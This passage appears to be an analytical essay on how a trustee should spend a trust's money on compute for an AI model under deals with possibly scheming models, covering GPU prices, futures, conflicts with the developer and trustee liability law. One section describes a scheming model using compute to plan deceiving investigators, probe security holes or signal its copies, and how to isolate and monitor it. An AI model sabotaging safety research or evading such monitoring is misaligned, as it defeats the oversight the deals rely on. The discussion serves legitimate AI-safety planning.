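Most of the gain came from new designs. The price Epoch AI uses for an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, only about 7% a year. A trust therefore benefits from the 49% rate only if an engineer can move its model to each new generation of chips and the model runs faster on them.

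Prices for AI output have fallen far more steeply. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the fastest falls were recent and may not continue. Epoch AI argues in a separate article that the high cost of running a model on newly solved tasks is therefore temporary.

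Using these figures as g would be a serious mistake for a trust that runs one particular model. Much of the fall came from newer, smaller models matching the scores of older, larger ones, and the trust can't switch models to save money. But if the model wants the answer to a question and doesn't mind who finds it, the trustee can use any model that is good enough. If the GPT-4 trend held, a research job that costs $40,000 now might then cost $1,000 in a year. The trustee should ask whether the model wants to do the thinking itself or only wants the result.

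### How the payment date decides the question

Some deals are complete within weeks, such as when a model reports a security hole, engineers confirm it, and the developer owes the payment. If the model asks for computing time, the trustee should buy it straight away, because t is close to zero and waiting gains almost nothing. Redwood Research also favours immediate payouts where a model can show its improved behaviour immediately, since each kept promise makes the next offer easier to believe.

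Other deals, such as a promise not to sabotage safety research, take years to check. Buying compute for such a deal now would be a mistake even if GPU rents were certain to rise next year. If a $300,000 server loses 40% of its value each year, it is worth about $1,800 after ten years, while $300,000 in bonds earning 3% after inflation grows to about $403,000. If the investigators find that the model cheated, the trustee can still transfer the bonds wherever the trust document directs.

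If a deal has partial payments, the trustee can buy computing with each early payment and leave the rest invested. If the model needs computing on a firm date between a few months and about three years away, and rents look likely to rise, a fixed-price rental contract may be worth having.

If the model also discounts later computing at a yearly rate d, the value of waiting becomes e^((r + g − d)t). A trustee can estimate d by offering the model choices between computing now and later. If it is indifferent between 100 hours today and 130 hours in a year, d is ln 1.3, or about 0.26. At Epoch AI's 49% rate and a 3% return, r + g is about 0.43, which is more than d, so the model should still prefer to wait. At the 6% rate, r + g is only about 0.09, so it should prefer to run now.

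Any yearly chance that the trust fails or that someone loses the weights also reduces r + g. A 5% yearly risk reduces it by about 0.05, enough to cancel most of the gain from waiting in a slow period.

A model with no preference about timing loses little by missing a low price. If a dollar had begun to buy 49% more computing each year from March 2026, the trust that could buy only 426,000 hours that month could have bought the equivalent of 588,000 H100-hours about nine months later. Waiting would not have helped a model that needed its hours in March.

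### Renting, reserving and owning

Once the trustee has decided to buy compute hours, the fair way to compare the options is by cost per useful hour, which is the total cost divided by the hours the model uses. Renting on demand has the highest hourly price but no charge for idle time. Reserved hours have a lower price, but the trust pays for them even if the model doesn't use them. If the trust owns the machine, it pays for the machine and the hosting whether or not the model runs.

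In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put the price of renting an H100 at $2.82 an hour short-term and $2.35 on a one-year contract. The table compares those prices with the cost of owning a $300,000 server that has eight H100s, costs $49,000 a year to run, and resells for $60,000. The cost of ownership also includes the interest the money would have earned at 4%, about $7,000 a year.

| Share of the year in use | Renting | Reserving for a year | Owning for five years | Owning for three years |
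|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.82 | $2.35 | $1.49 | $1.94 |
| 70% | $2.82 | $3.36 | $2.13 | $2.78 |
| 50% | $2.82 | $4.70 | $2.98 | $3.89 |
| 10% | $2.82 | $23.50 | $14.88 | $19.44 |

A reservation is cheaper than renting only if the model uses more than 83% of the hours. Owning is cheaper than renting above 53% use if the server lasts five years, and above 69% if it lasts three. A model that runs for a few weeks a year should almost always rent.

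IntuitionLabs, relying on a vendor's figures, estimates that owning an H100 breaks even after 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use. The result for the server in the table is similar. Running it full time saves about $149,000 a year compared with renting at $2.82, which repays the $300,000 in 24 months. But at the October 2025 rent of $1.70, the saving is only about $70,000 a year, and repayment takes more than four years. Trustees will also underestimate the cost of owning if they compare rents with chip prices alone. Eight H100s cost $208,000 at Epoch AI's price, which excludes the rest of the server.

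The cheapest option may not be available. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. Half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none, and some large providers had stopped renting single servers. Providers were also asking for larger prepayments, sometimes more than 20% even on contracts of four years or longer. A trustee who has promised the model compute by a certain date may therefore need to reserve GPUs, even at 60% use. SemiAnalysis has an interest in this market because it helps AI companies find GPUs to rent.

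Hourly prices per chip can also mislead a trustee who is choosing between chips. Suppose the model's file is one terabyte. An eight-H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the trust needs two servers. At September prices, those sixteen H100s cost $52.48 an hour. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold the file on one server, and at $4.56 each they cost $36.48 an hour. Running the model on H200s is therefore 30% cheaper, even though each H200 costs 39% more per hour than an H100.

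Speed matters as much as memory. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on leading workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier. Part of that gain probably comes from better software, and an old model might not benefit much from it. At the September prices from 정, a B200 cost a little over twice as much as an H100, so it was the better buy if it ran the trust's model more than about twice as fast. An engineer can test this by renting each chip for an hour.

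### Futures on GPU rents

A trustee who needs computing in two years could use a futures contract to protect against rising rents without choosing a provider now. CME Group, the exchange company that lists crude oil futures, has designed contracts for two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the B200. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, explains that each contract represents one month's rent of one GPU. The parties settle in cash against a price index from a firm called Silicon Data, so no chips or hours of computing change hands.

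Suppose the trust will need eight H100s for twelve months. The trustee buys 96 contracts, each covering about 730 hours, at $3.11 an hour. If the index averages $4.11 when the contracts settle, the trust receives about $70,000, enough to cover a rise of $1 an hour in its rent. If the index averages $2.11, the trust loses about $70,000 on the contracts but saves about that much on rent.

The trustee still needs ready cash. An exchange collects losses as prices move, so the trust might have to pay most of the $70,000 a year before it rents anything. The protection also falls short if the trust's own price moves differently from the index. EconoTimes gave completed and advertised H100 prices for October that were 79 cents apart, so such gaps are possible. If the index rises by 30 cents and the trust's provider raises its rate by 80 cents, the futures cover less than half the increase. They would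 also pay only cash, which is of limited use when every provider has sold out.

For now, the question is theoretical. CME planned to start trading compute futures on October 5, 2026, but on September 21 the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), extended its review to November 9 because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). CME then agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime (金融界, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*, 2026). Counted from November 9, that takes the review to about January 8, 2027. CME had earlier objected to the delay, complaining that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026).

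The regulator's caution seems justified, because companies negotiate most GPU rents privately and a few large suppliers could move the published price. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. In one of them, described by 金融界, Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the startup Compute Desk, warned that an index built on short-term rentals would be cheap to manipulate because so few trades feed into it.

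If the CFTC approves the contracts on GPU rents, the Uniform Prudent Investor Act does not forbid a trustee to buy them. The trustee should buy only enough to cover the hours the model will need, because any more would be a bet on rents. The contracts will extend at most three years ahead, so they can't protect a model due to run in 2046 from rising rents. Until they exist, a fixed-price rental agreement offers much the same protection and also provides the computing itself.

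### Why Nvidia shares are a poor substitute

Nvidia shares are easy for a trustee to buy, but they can fall even when GPUs are scarce. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the shares were down nearly half from their October high, while H100 rents were up nearly 60% in a year, to about $3.11 an hour on Silicon Data's index.

Renting eight H100s for a year at that price costs about $218,000, compared with about $136,000 a year earlier. A trustee who had put $200,000 into Nvidia shares at the October high would have had little more than $100,000 left to pay the larger bill. The shares can therefore lose value just when the trust needs them, although the two changes cover different periods and don't prove that share prices and rents always move in opposite directions.

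Nvidia's share price depends on the profit investors expect from future sales of new chips, while the trust's bill depends on today's rent for existing ones. A single event can lower the share price and raise rents. The financial site ZeroHedge, cited by 星島日報, suggests that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, so companies that would have bought GPUs had to rent them. That would reduce Nvidia's sales and raise rents. Nvidia shares may still belong in the reserve fund as one holding among many, but not as protection against rises in the price of compute.

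### Buying compute from the developer

The developer that funded the trust may also be the easiest company to buy compute from, and it might be the only one with permission to run the model. It then has an interest in the price and timing of the purchase.

Suppose a developer gives the trust $1 million, and the trustee spends all of it on the developer's own GPUs at $3.53 an hour. The trust gets about 283,000 hours, 22% fewer than the 365,000 it could have bought at the $2.74 an hour other customers were paying elsewhere. The developer gets its $1 million back. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, and they cost $0.70 an hour to run, the gift cost the developer about $198,000. If the developer could have rented them to someone else, it gave up more, but the trust's shortfall is the same.

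An independent trustee may legally buy from the developer that set up the trust, because the duty of loyalty binds the trustee, not the developer. If the trustee works for the developer or owns a large stake in it, the purchase may involve a conflict between the trustee's duty and personal interests. Under section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary can usually have a court undo a transaction affected by such a conflict, unless the trust document or a court approved it. A purpose trust has no beneficiary, but section 110 gives a beneficiary's rights to the person appointed to enforce the trust. That person could therefore probably challenge the purchase, though no court has ruled on a case like this.

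Before buying from the developer, a trustee should get written quotes from two unrelated providers for the same chips and contract length, and show them to the enforcer. If nobody else may run the model, the rent for similar GPUs elsewhere is still a fair starting point for the price, with a reasonable addition for the developer's work. The contract should require a refund for unused hours if the developer closes or withdraws the model. Paying monthly is safer than handing the whole gift back to the developer in advance.

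The developer may influence more than the price. It trained the model, and could have trained it, deliberately or not, to prefer the developer's own service. The trustee can test for this by offering the same hours of compute on another company's machines and seeing whether the request changes. A developer that hosts the model may also be able to read everything the model writes, and a model that knows this might not use its time as intended.

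### The objection to giving the model compute at all

Redwood Research proposes deals with models that may have dangerous goals, and one of its suggested payments is "computing power to strategize". A critic could reasonably object to selling this to a model suspected of scheming, which might use it to plan how to mislead investigators, look for security holes, or write messages for other copies of itself. The model couldn't do any of these things with money in bonds unless a person helped, so turning the money into compute adds a risk.

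Redwood Research limits its proposal to models with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A developer may already run such a model on thousands of GPUs, so eight more add little to what it can do. This answers worries about the amount of compute better than worries about supervision, because the developer monitors its copies and a small trust's server might have no monitoring. A trustee should not give the model more freedom than it had at the developer without expert advice that this is safe.

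Refusing all compute also has a drawback. Some models may want little except to run, and an offer that excludes running would not persuade them to reveal their faults or stop sabotaging research. If the deal works, people learn about a dangerous model early, and that benefit could far outweigh the risk from a few supervised hours, though nobody has measured either one.

The risk depends heavily on how the model is run. An engineer can run it on a machine with no network connection and no tools that act on the outside world, and can prevent it from training itself or another model. Someone must be able to stop it at any time. Reading all of its output is harder. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, 875 hours of running time produce about 158 million tokens, or some 118 million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute nearly 7,900 hours to read. In practice, the trustee would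 have to use another model as the main monitor, or let only a short final statement leave the machine and keep the rest sealed for investigators.

Waiting also helps with safety, because a finished model does not grow more capable in storage, while defences against it should improve and later investigators may know whether it kept its side of the deal. Unless the model strongly prefers to run now, safety and the price of hardware will often both be reasons to wait.

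A trustee who can't arrange safe conditions should refuse the request. Section 404 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a trust's purposes to be lawful and not contrary to public policy, and Redwood Research would bar its trustees from actively endangering humanity. The trustee can keep the money invested and offer something less risky, such as the charitable gifts that Fish made for Claude. The refusal should name the missing condition and set a date for reconsidering the request, because the trustee could otherwise withhold the money indefinitely by saying that conditions are not yet safe.

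## When the trustee must pay for losses

A trustee is not liable merely because compute doubled in price after the trustee refused to buy it, or because nobody wants to rent the machines the trustee bought. A claimant must show that the trustee broke a duty and that the breach caused the trust to lose money. Under section 1003 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who committed no breach is not liable for a loss, a fall in value or a missed profit. Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires a court to judge the trustee's decision on the facts at the time.

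### A $21 million award that shrank to $641,494

In 1957 Seymour Knox II created a trust for his son's children and funded it with about $325,000 of shares in the retailer Woolworth and in the bank that became trustee. Howe (2010), in *Matter of HSBC Bank USA N.A.*, found that the bank had managed the trust negligently and ordered it to pay $21,437,084.

Much of the award was compound interest. Howe thought the bank should have sold one batch of the Woolworth shares in January 1957, when it was worth $44,750. The bank sold it five months later for $40,188. The difference was less than $5,000, but with 9% interest compounded for 53 years, the damages for this batch came to $596,514.

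In June 2012 an appeal court overturned nearly all of the award, in a decision that Cetient publishes. The judges noted that the trust's capital had grown by more than $1.75 million and that the trust had earned over $1.5 million in income. They found that holding too much of a rising share had caused no loss, and that the bank was not in breach just because other investments might have earned more. The bank's one mistake was to hold Woolworth shares after March 1, 1995, when the company stopped paying dividends. The trust was meant to give Knox's grandchildren an income, so the bank no longer had a good reason to keep the shares. On that basis, the damages came to $641,494, according to the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department's decision in *HSBC Bank USA N.A. v Seymour H. Knox, IV* (2017).

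For a GPU held for use, the equivalent date is probably when the model stops using it, plus a reasonable time to find a buyer. A trustee who keeps the GPU for eighteen months past that date without a reason would owe the value it lost in those months, but not the value it lost while the model was running on it.

### Selling H100s before rents rose

Suppose a trustee sold eight spare H100 servers in October 2025, when a one-year contract cost $1.70 per GPU-hour. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35. If the trustee had collected several offers, taken the best one and recorded why the model didn't need the servers, a claim against the trustee should fail because there was no breach. At the time of the sale, it was reasonable to expect rents to keep falling.

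The trustee would be in breach if a dealer had offered $230,000 a server in writing and the trustee carelessly sold for $200,000. The trust would have lost $240,000 on the eight servers. It could not also claim the later rise in prices, because a careful trustee would have sold in October too. LexPlug's *In re Rothko*, a summary of a New York case about the painter Mark Rothko's estate, gives the same rule: a trustee who merely sells too cheaply owes the difference in value at the time of sale.

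Rothko's executors had done worse, because two of them had conflicts of interest when they disposed of his paintings. In such cases a court can award the property's value at the date of judgment, including any rise since the sale. If the trustee had sold the servers to their own company for $200,000 each and they were worth $260,000 each by the date of judgment, the trustee might owe $480,000. The third executor, Levine, knew of his colleagues' conflicts but failed to stop the sales, and the court found that he too had breached his duty. A passive member of a board of trustees could breach their duty in the same way.

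If the model needed the servers, selling them could be a breach even at a good price. A trust that rents a replacement server full time at $2.35 per GPU-hour, instead of running its own at $0.70, pays about $116,000 more a year. But it avoids the server's loss of value and earns interest on the sale price. If a $230,000 server would have lost 40% of its value in the year and the sale price earned 4%, the net loss is only about $14,000. This figure doesn't include the harm to the trust's purpose if no provider had a server to rent and the model could not run.

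A trustee who kept spare servers through the winter with no plan, then sold them at a profit, may have breached the duty without causing a loss. The trustee would probably owe nothing, though a court could still reduce their pay or remove them.

### Lost capital and restoration

When a trustee negligently keeps an asset too long, New York courts use the lost-capital method. They subtract the eventual sale price from the asset's value on the date the trustee should have sold it. If a trustee should have sold twelve servers for $3.6 million but sold them 30 months later for $1.5 million, the lost capital is $2.1 million. The court may then add interest and credit the trustee for income from the servers.

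The method takes its modern form from the Janes case, about the bank that kept too many Kodak shares. According to the New York Court of Appeals, the trial judge awarded $6,080,269, based on what the money would have earned in the bank's own diversified share fund. The Appellate Division used lost capital instead, which reduced the award to $4,065,029, and the Court of Appeals affirmed the reduced award. Accumulated interest made it more than twice the $1.84 million that the shares were worth in September 1973.

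New York Law Journal's *Calculating Damages Over Mismanaged Assets* (2005) explains that damages can change considerably depending on whether the court adds interest before or after subtracting the sale price. At 6% a year, $3.6 million grows to about $4.16 million in 30 months, and subtracting the $1.5 million sale price leaves $2.66 million. If the court instead adds interest only to the $2.1 million difference, the total is $2.43 million. The wording of *Matter of Kellogg's Trust*, a 1962 case that the journal treats as the classic statement, supports adding interest first. At the 9% rate Howe used, adding interest first would give $2.97 million.

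Section 1002 of the Uniform Trust Code, which Utah Legislature's *Damages for breach of trust* (2025) follows, uses a broader measure. The trustee owes the greater of the amount needed to restore the trust to where it would have been without the breach and the trustee's own profit from the breach. If the trustee would have put the $3.6 million into a portfolio that earned 6% a year, restoration also costs $2.66 million. But if that portfolio had lost 20% over the 30 months, the trust would have had $2.88 million, and the trustee would owe only $1.38 million. The lost-capital figure would still be $2.1 million before interest.

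The profit rule deters a trustee from using trust property for its own business. Suppose a cloud company is the trustee and runs its customers' jobs on the trust's idle server without permission. It earns $150,000, and the extra use reduces the server's resale value by $20,000. The trustee owes $150,000. California's *Probate Code section 16440* also covers profit the trust would have made, but lets a court excuse a trustee who acted reasonably and in good faith.

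### Giving credit for rent and tax

Courts developed the lost-capital method for shares, which usually keep their value when they pay a dividend. The method can give strange results for hardware, because a GPU wears out and becomes obsolete while it earns rent.

In the Janes formula, income from the asset "should offset any interest awarded". Read literally, the trustee would still owe the full $2.1 million even if the servers had earned more than that in rent. *Kellogg's Trust* instead subtracts income from the whole claim. The table compares the two readings for the twelve servers, with interest at 6%. The rent figures are based on customers using the servers 70% of the time, after subtracting annual running costs of $49,000 per server.

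| Rent kept by the trust over 30 months | Rent reduces interest only | Rent reduces the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 million | $2.66 million |
| $1.03 million, at $1.70 per GPU-hour | $2.10 million | $1.63 million |
| $2.56 million, at $2.74 per GPU-hour | $2.10 million | $0.10 million |

The right-hand column seems much fairer for a wasting asset, because part of the rent pays for the value the GPUs have lost. The 2012 Knox judgment also supports it, because the judges approved a running balance that grows with interest each year and shrinks with each dividend or sale. Under that method, the trust in the last row would have lost nothing. A settlor could avoid the dispute by stating in the trust document that rent counts against the whole loss.

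Tax can also reduce the claim. The judges in the Knox appeal held that the calculation must allow for capital gains tax on the sale the trustee should have made. Suppose the trust inherited the developer's tax position and owes 20% on the whole price of any sale. It would have kept $2.88 million of the $3.6 million, and it actually kept $1.2 million of the $1.5 million. Tax would therefore reduce its lost capital from $2.1 million to $1.68 million.

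### Proving a loss in England

English courts award equitable compensation, which aims to put the trust fund where it would have been without the breach. In *Target Holdings v Redferns* (1995), the House of Lords held that a court should assess the loss at the date of trial with the full benefit of hindsight. A court can therefore use later prices to work out the loss from a careless decision, though not to decide whether the decision was careless.

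The claimant must still prove that a careful trustee would have achieved a better result. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), Georgina Nestle inherited a fund worth about £269,000, which her grandfather had left in trust in 1922. She argued that proper management would have made it worth more than £1 million. The bank had misunderstood its investment powers for years, taken no legal advice on them and failed to review the fund regularly. The Court of Appeal criticised the bank severely but dismissed her claim because she couldn't show that these failures had caused a loss. A bank that understood its powers might reasonably have made much the same investments.

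A similar claim about GPUs could be easier to prove. Nestle had to reconstruct decades of choices between shares and bonds, but an enforcer may be able to produce usage logs showing that a server stood idle from a certain day, along with a dealer's offer from that week. The claim would be harder to prove if the trustee might reasonably have kept the server as a spare. Poor records would not prove the loss, but a trustee with no records will struggle to give a convincing reason for the delay.

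Gains elsewhere in the fund do not normally offset a loss from a breach. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), however, the judge let the bank set a profit on one property development against a loss on another because both came from the same policy. A trustee who wrongly speculated in GPUs might likewise set profitable sales against loss-making ones, but could not expect to count gains on government bonds.

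### Who can sue, and who gets the money

Utah's section 1002 makes a trustee liable "to the beneficiaries affected", which is awkward for a trust without beneficiaries. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Damages for breach of trust* omits those words, so it fits a purpose trust better. In other states, the enforcer should be able to sue because section 110 of the code gives the enforcer a beneficiary's rights. A co-trustee or replacement trustee can also sue.

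The choice of enforcer matters because usually no public official will step in to enforce a noncharitable trust. In Janes, the New York Attorney-General objected to the bank's accounts, but did so on behalf of the charities that were to benefit. The code lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but gives the settlor of a noncharitable trust no similar right. Even if it did, a developer that regretted its promise would be a poor choice to enforce it.

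Recovered money belongs to the trust, not to the person who sued for it. In the Knox case, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, explained that damages replace capital lost by the trust, not by its beneficiaries. This principle suits a trust for a model because the enforcer doesn't need to identify a human who lost money. The $2.66 million in the example goes back into the fund to pay for computing.

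Money is a poor remedy if the trustee loses the only copy of the weights. The file may have had no market value, so a court could find that the trustee owes almost nothing to restore the trust's value. If the loss makes the trust's purpose impossible, any damages might go to whoever receives the leftover property. If that is the developer, it could profit from the loss of the model it made a promise to. The trust document should name a substitute purpose for the money, such as a charity the model had asked to support. It could also set a sum that the trustee must pay for losing the weights, though a court might not enforce a sum that looks like a penalty.

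The settlor should set aside some of the fund for the enforcer's litigation, because an enforcer with no budget could not afford a case on the scale of Knox. In that case, Howe ordered the bank to pay $1,050,438 for the minor beneficiaries' court-appointed guardian and $328,134 for the adult beneficiaries' lawyers, but the appeal court cancelled both orders, partly because the bank had not acted in bad faith.

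### Why the model's consent does not excuse the trustee

Under section 1009 of the code, an adult beneficiary who consents to a breach generally can't sue over it later if the beneficiary knew the important facts and the trustee did not obtain the consent improperly. Consent can sometimes be implicit. Mondaq's *Recent Cases of Interest to Fiduciaries* describes an American case in which the court held that a beneficiary who had received regular account statements had consented to the trustee's investments.

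A model has no legal claim to give up, so neither its agreement nor a monthly statement would protect the trustee. Unless the trust document allows it, the enforcer probably can't forgive a serious breach either, because the rights under section 110 exist to enforce the trust. A trustee who wants certainty before a risky purchase could ask a court for instructions.

A stable request from the model can still help show that a purchase served the trust's purpose, though not that the price was fair. A trustee might also want to rely on the model's advice about the market. In the Knox case, the bank bought two stocks that were not on its approved list because Seymour Knox III, the beneficiaries' father, told it to, although he was not a trustee. It later sold them at losses of $9,690 and $4,601. The judges found no breach, because the trust document protected good-faith reliance on "counsel" and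 Knox was a knowledgeable investor who wanted his children's trust to succeed. A capable model might know more about GPU prices than many stockbrokers, but a model whose developer suspects it of scheming is much harder to trust than Knox was. The trustee should check its advice with somebody independent.

### Reliance, delegation and time limits

Section 1006 of the code protects a trustee who reasonably relies on the words of the trust document. If the document requires the trustee to keep four named servers until 2029, the trustee should not have to pay for their fall in value, even if a court later reads the clause differently. The protection would not cover losses from keeping a server the document doesn't name, or from leaving the four named servers unplugged.

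Section 1007 covers events the trustee did not know about. Suppose the trust must stop paying for computing when investigators conclude that the model broke its agreement, and the developer keeps their report secret for two months. A trustee who had taken reasonable care to find out whether investigators had reached that conclusion would not be liable for payments made during those two months.

A trustee who takes care in choosing and supervising a contract engineer is normally not liable if the engineer ruins a server, but may have to pursue the engineer for the trust's loss. English law has a similar rule in section 23 of the Trustee Act 2000. A trustee can't delegate to a model in this way because a model can't owe the trust a legal duty.

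Section 1005 of the Uniform Trust Code also limits the time to sue. A beneficiary has one year after the trustee sends a report that adequately discloses the possible claim and states the deadline. Without such a report, the limit is generally five years after the trustee leaves office, the beneficiary's interest ends or the trust ends. Under the code, the trust document can't extend these deadlines. A report to the enforcer would probably start the one-year period, so in a trust that will not run its model until 2046, a claim could expire almost twenty years before anyone loads the weights. The enforcer should have an engineer read each report well before the year ends.

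The usual English time limit for suing a trustee is six years, with exceptions for fraud and for property the trustee still holds. English courts can also excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused", under section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925. They tend to excuse paid professionals less readily.

### What an exculpatory clause can cover

An exculpatory clause frees the trustee from liability for some breaches. Under section 1008 of the code, it cannot protect a trustee who acts in bad faith or with reckless indifference to the trust's purposes or the beneficiaries' interests. It is also invalid if the trustee abused the settlor's confidence to have it included. A trustee who drafted the clause must prove that it is fair and that the settlor knew what it contained.

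The drafting rule protects an inexperienced settlor from a professional trustee. An AI developer has lawyers and may be happy with a trustee whom nobody can hold to account. The model bears the loss from a wide exculpation clause, but section 1008 doesn't require anyone to explain the clause to it.

England permits wider clauses. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), a clause excused the trustees from any loss not caused by their "actual fraud", and the Court of Appeal upheld it, even for gross negligence. Lord Justice Millett held that trustees have an irreducible core of obligations, which includes acting honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries but does not include duties of skill and care. Under such a clause, a trustee who forgot about $500,000 of expiring cloud credit would probably owe nothing, but one who knowingly let it expire to please the developer would not be acting in good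 faith and could be liable.

Under a New York statute, a will cannot excuse its trustee from using reasonable care. In Knox, the court refused to extend this rule to trusts that people create while alive, although some lower courts had begun to do so. A developer's trust would not be created by a will, so the rule would probably not apply to it.

### Companies that the trustee does not supervise

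A settlor can also limit the trustee's duties instead of the liability for breaching them. In *Bartlett*, the bank was the sole trustee of a trust with a controlling shareholding in a company, and the judge held that the bank should have supervised the company's management. Lawyers responded with "anti-Bartlett" clauses, which exclude the duty to enquire into or supervise such a company, as the Ontario Bar Association's *Zhang Hong Li and others v DBS Bank* explains.

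The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal gave the leading decision on these clauses in November 2019. According to Sovereign Group's *Hong Kong court confirms effectiveness of anti-Bartlett clauses*, the trust's only asset was the single share in Wise Lords, a company whose sole director was another company. Ji Zhengrong, one of the settlors, directed the investments, which lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis. The lower courts held the trustee liable for failing to supervise them, despite the clause.

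The final court reversed that result. O'Brien and Lindley (2019) write in *Zhang Hong Li v DBS Bank* that a trustee has no "high level supervisory duty" over the company's investments if the trust's terms exclude supervision. The parties had already settled, but Mayer Brown (2020), which acted for the winning side, reports that the court gave judgment anyway because the case was of general importance. According to 5 Stone Buildings, the chambers of the winning barrister, the trust was governed by Jersey law and the decision was unanimous.

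Jersey law does not allow a trust document to excuse gross negligence. The lower courts had found gross negligence, but this rule did not help the claimants because the trustee had no duty to supervise. An anti-Bartlett clause can therefore protect a trustee where an exculpatory clause would fail.

If a trust holds its GPUs through a company, an anti-Bartlett clause would have much the same effect as the British Virgin Islands' VISTA statute. If the directors left the servers idle for two years, the trustee might owe nothing for failing to notice, and the enforcer might have no direct claim against the directors. The clause should therefore list grounds for intervention, as a VISTA trust can, and require the company to send the enforcer its usage logs every quarter. The Hong Kong ruling doesn't bind courts in England or the United States. An American court might ask whether a clause that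 removed every duty over the trust's main asset was an attempt to avoid section 1008.

### How much liability the trustee should keep

A professional trustee has good reason to refuse to hold GPUs without some protection. If it charges 1% a year on a $5 million trust, it earns $50,000, so a $2.1 million award would cost it 42 years of fees. Even a successful defence can be expensive. *Dime Store Stock Costs Litigants Millions* estimates that HSBC's legal fees in the Knox case probably exceeded what was left in the trust. HSBC also paid $6.5 million, about ten times the damages eventually calculated, under a settlement it had agreed shortly before the 2012 ruling.

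Fear of liability could also make a trustee sell hardware that the model needs. The trustee could easily defend the sale as diversification and would avoid any dispute over falling GPU prices, but the model might then have no machine to run on when rental capacity sold out. Good records reduce the risk of liability, though they can't guarantee that a judge will agree with the trustee's decision. Foley & Lardner's *Recent New York cases highlight the perils of asset concentration* reports that courts repeatedly criticised banks for keeping poor records.

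Very wide protection for trustees has the opposite problem. The model is supposed to cooperate because independent people will use the money as promised. If those people can forget the credits, lose the file or ignore an idle server without paying anything, the model has less reason to believe the offer, and its developer could have chosen them for that reason. Nobody has measured how much a liability clause changes a model's willingness to cooperate, though a human creditor would want to read the clause.

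The best compromise is probably to excuse the trustee for falls in the market value of named machines while the model uses them, but to keep ordinary liability for work the trustee can control, such as obtaining quotes, tracking expiry dates, checking usage logs and selling surplus hardware promptly. The settlor could cap damages for honest mistakes at the amount the trustee can insure, with no cap for dishonesty, self-dealing or recklessness. The trustee should get no protection for failing to keep a second copy of the weights, because storing one is cheap and damages could not recreate the file.
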